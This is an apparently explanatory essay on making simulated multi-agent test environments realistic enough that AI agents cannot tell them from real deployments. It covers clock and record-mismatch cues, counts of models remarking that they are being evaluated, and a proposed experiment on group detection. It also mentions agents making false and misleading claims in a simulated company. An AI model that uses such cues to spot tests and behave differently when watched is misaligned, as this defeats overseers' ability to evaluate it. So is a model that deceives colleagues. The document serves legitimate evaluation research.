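But a clock that moves with every tool call can be a cue, as it was in the company that Taraz and colleagues simulated. One agent worked out that each check for messages took about five seconds, so waiting four minutes would take about 48 checks. Irregular steps copied from recorded sessions would be harder to spot. All agents must also share the same clock. A clock that follows real time avoids artificial steps, but then a simulated week takes a week to run.

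The habitat also shows how easily a builder can overestimate the effect of repairs. After the repairs, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in only three of the reports that agents wrote across 672 episodes. Some models also returned their reasoning. During the first six shifts, Grok 4.7 used such words in its reasoning in 54 of 72 episodes, compared with 11 of 140 for the older Grok 4.6. Among three versions of GPT-6, the share ranged from 3% to 34%. These counts are rough, because an agent can also use the words when thinking about how to model the plant. Even so, a builder who reads only what agents write to each other would miss most of these remarks.

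### Tests built from real records

A simulator built from real records keeps their ordinary inconsistencies, so the builder doesn't have to invent them. Williams and colleagues took anonymised conversations from an earlier deployment, cut them off at some point and had a new model write the next response. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real deployments. The rate for the simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

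The coding sessions were harder, because the agent's tools depend on files and services outside the conversation. OpenAI had a language model play the tools and gave it four aids:

- the original session, including its tool results and temporary failures
- the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and their answers
- read-only access to network services.

Together these raised the win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. A builder of a simulated office could likewise record the delay before each update reached each calendar and replay those delays. This would reproduce the bursts of mismatches that independent random errors lack.

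According to Williams and colleagues, the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. Groups of agents would leave the recorded path sooner, because one agent's new action changes what the other agents should see. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 10% chance of departing from the record in the first hour. A group of ten would still be on it at the end of the hour in 35% of sessions, and a group of 50 in 0.5%. Once a group leaves the record, the simulator has to generate events itself, and needs the log to keep them consistent.

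Real records also contain private information, and they cover only situations that have already occurred. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Using the real services instead would solve the consistency problem, but an untested model could then do the damage the test is meant to predict.

Anthropic is also moving towards tests built from real material. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report describes scenarios that start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure. The company also plans to keep safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after release. That seems wise, because most published win rates are far from the limits for even small groups.

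Ahlqvist and colleagues tested two methods that can make a scenario more realistic without real records of the situation. In one, the auditor drafts several versions of each action, a copy of the target model criticises them, and the auditor proceeds with the version that looks most like real use. The other runs the target inside the software that coding agents normally use. The first method multiplies the computing required and makes audits drift from their purpose. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the audit followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Misconduct also became less obvious and more gradual, which changed what the audits measured.

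In a simulated office, editing each agent's view separately to make it more realistic could add contradictions, since the most plausible date for one agent's calendar may differ from the date its colleague sees. The critic would have to check every change against the log.

Some builders also filter their results. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one set of audits from transcripts in which the model doesn't say it is being evaluated, but calls this filter far from enough. The filter removes many more runs when the test involves a group. If each of 50 agents independently voices suspicion in 2% of runs, only 36% of runs contain no such remark.

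### Fewer facts, fewer agents or fewer messages

A builder can also make the requirement easier to meet by simplifying the test. Halving the number of shared facts doubles the permitted error rate per copy, but it also gives the agents less reason to coordinate, and the test may be meant to study coordination. Cutting the group from 100 agents to 25 doubles the permitted δ, but the result may not be a good guide to what 100 agents would do.

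Limiting communication is more tempting because it leaves the office unchanged. It reduces M, so it helps against small differences in the mismatch rate. It helps much less against private cues, because one bit from each agent keeps 64% of the information. It also helps much less against a contradiction in a record that two agents must discuss anyway.

The limit on communication is also a cue unless deployed agents work under the same limit. Suppose 95% of real offices give their agents a message channel and the test doesn't. The missing channel then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05 = 20, or about 3 nats. This is 24 times the whole allowance of 0.125 nats, and each agent can notice it without help from the others.

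Restricting messages also changes the behaviour under test. No published experiment seems to have measured how much, but Taraz and colleagues tested a related change. When they stopped telling Dan's agent to press its colleagues for reasons, the share of agents making false claims fell from 30% to 13%, while the share misleading others with true statements rose from 41% to 52%. If one agent's questions can change the kind of deception this much, banning most messages could too.

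*AgentWorld* lets builders set who can talk to whom in each simulation, which would make the effect easy to measure. In most tests, it is probably better to leave the channel as it would be in real use and read the messages. The messages show which contradictions the agents found, so the builder knows what to repair.

### An experiment to measure the relation

An experiment could test these limits by varying the number of agents and how much they may write. For example, it could test nine combinations, using groups of 4, 16 and 64 agents and allowing each agent no messages, ten short messages or as many as it likes.

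Each combination needs both simulated and real sessions with the same roles, tasks, length and message allowance. A company that already uses groups of agents could supply the real sessions. These should include some misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour doesn't reveal which sessions are tests. For the same reason, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which studies single agents, includes 10 sessions labelled as misaligned among its 30 real ones. It also compares the win rate of each simulated continuation with that of the real session it continues, which shows how much realism the simulation lost.

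The researchers would plant a known discrepancy in half of the simulated sessions and half of the real ones. It could be a faint cue in every view, a single contradiction between two copies, or a slightly raised mismatch rate. In the real sessions, it has to be something harmless, such as a wrong room number for a meeting that nobody needs to attend. Planting discrepancies in both kinds of session separates their effect from the effects of other differences between a simulation and a real office.

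The researchers would score each session in three ways:

- After the session, they ask a copy of each agent how likely it is that the office was simulated. Using copies keeps the question from influencing the work.
- They let the copies discuss the question within the session's message allowance and give one group answer. In groups without messages, they add up the individual scores instead.
- They give one model all the views together, which shows roughly how much evidence there was to find.

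They should also count remarks that agents made without being asked, after removing those that merely describe the agents' situation correctly.

How pooled d′ grows with group size would show which kind of cue matters. If it doubles each time the group quadruples, the agents are pooling independent private cues. If it levels off, their cues are correlated or they aren't sharing them. If groups that can talk do better than the summed scores of groups that can't, the agents have probably found comparison cues. If the single reader also does better than the summed scores, that would confirm it.

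The sample size must count groups, because agents in one group see the same files and read each other's messages. Taraz and colleagues likewise note that interacting agents in one run are not independent samples. With n simulated and n real groups, the standard error of d′ is about √(2/n) when d′ is small. Detecting a pooled d′ of 0.5 with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

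Rounding up to 64 gives 128 groups per combination and 1,152 in total, half of them real. The same groups can show whether a planted discrepancy shifts the group's score by half a standard deviation, since 64 of the 128 have one. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in d′ between two combinations takes twice as many groups.

A builder who only wants to certify one simulator needs to test just one combination, but in more sessions. If the true pooled d′ is 0.25, the builder needs about 200 simulated and 200 real groups to show with 95% confidence that d′ is below 0.5, again with 80% power. The full experiment would take about 32,000 agent runs, three-quarters of them in the groups of 64. Researchers with a smaller budget could start with groups of 4 and 16, which need about 7,700 runs.
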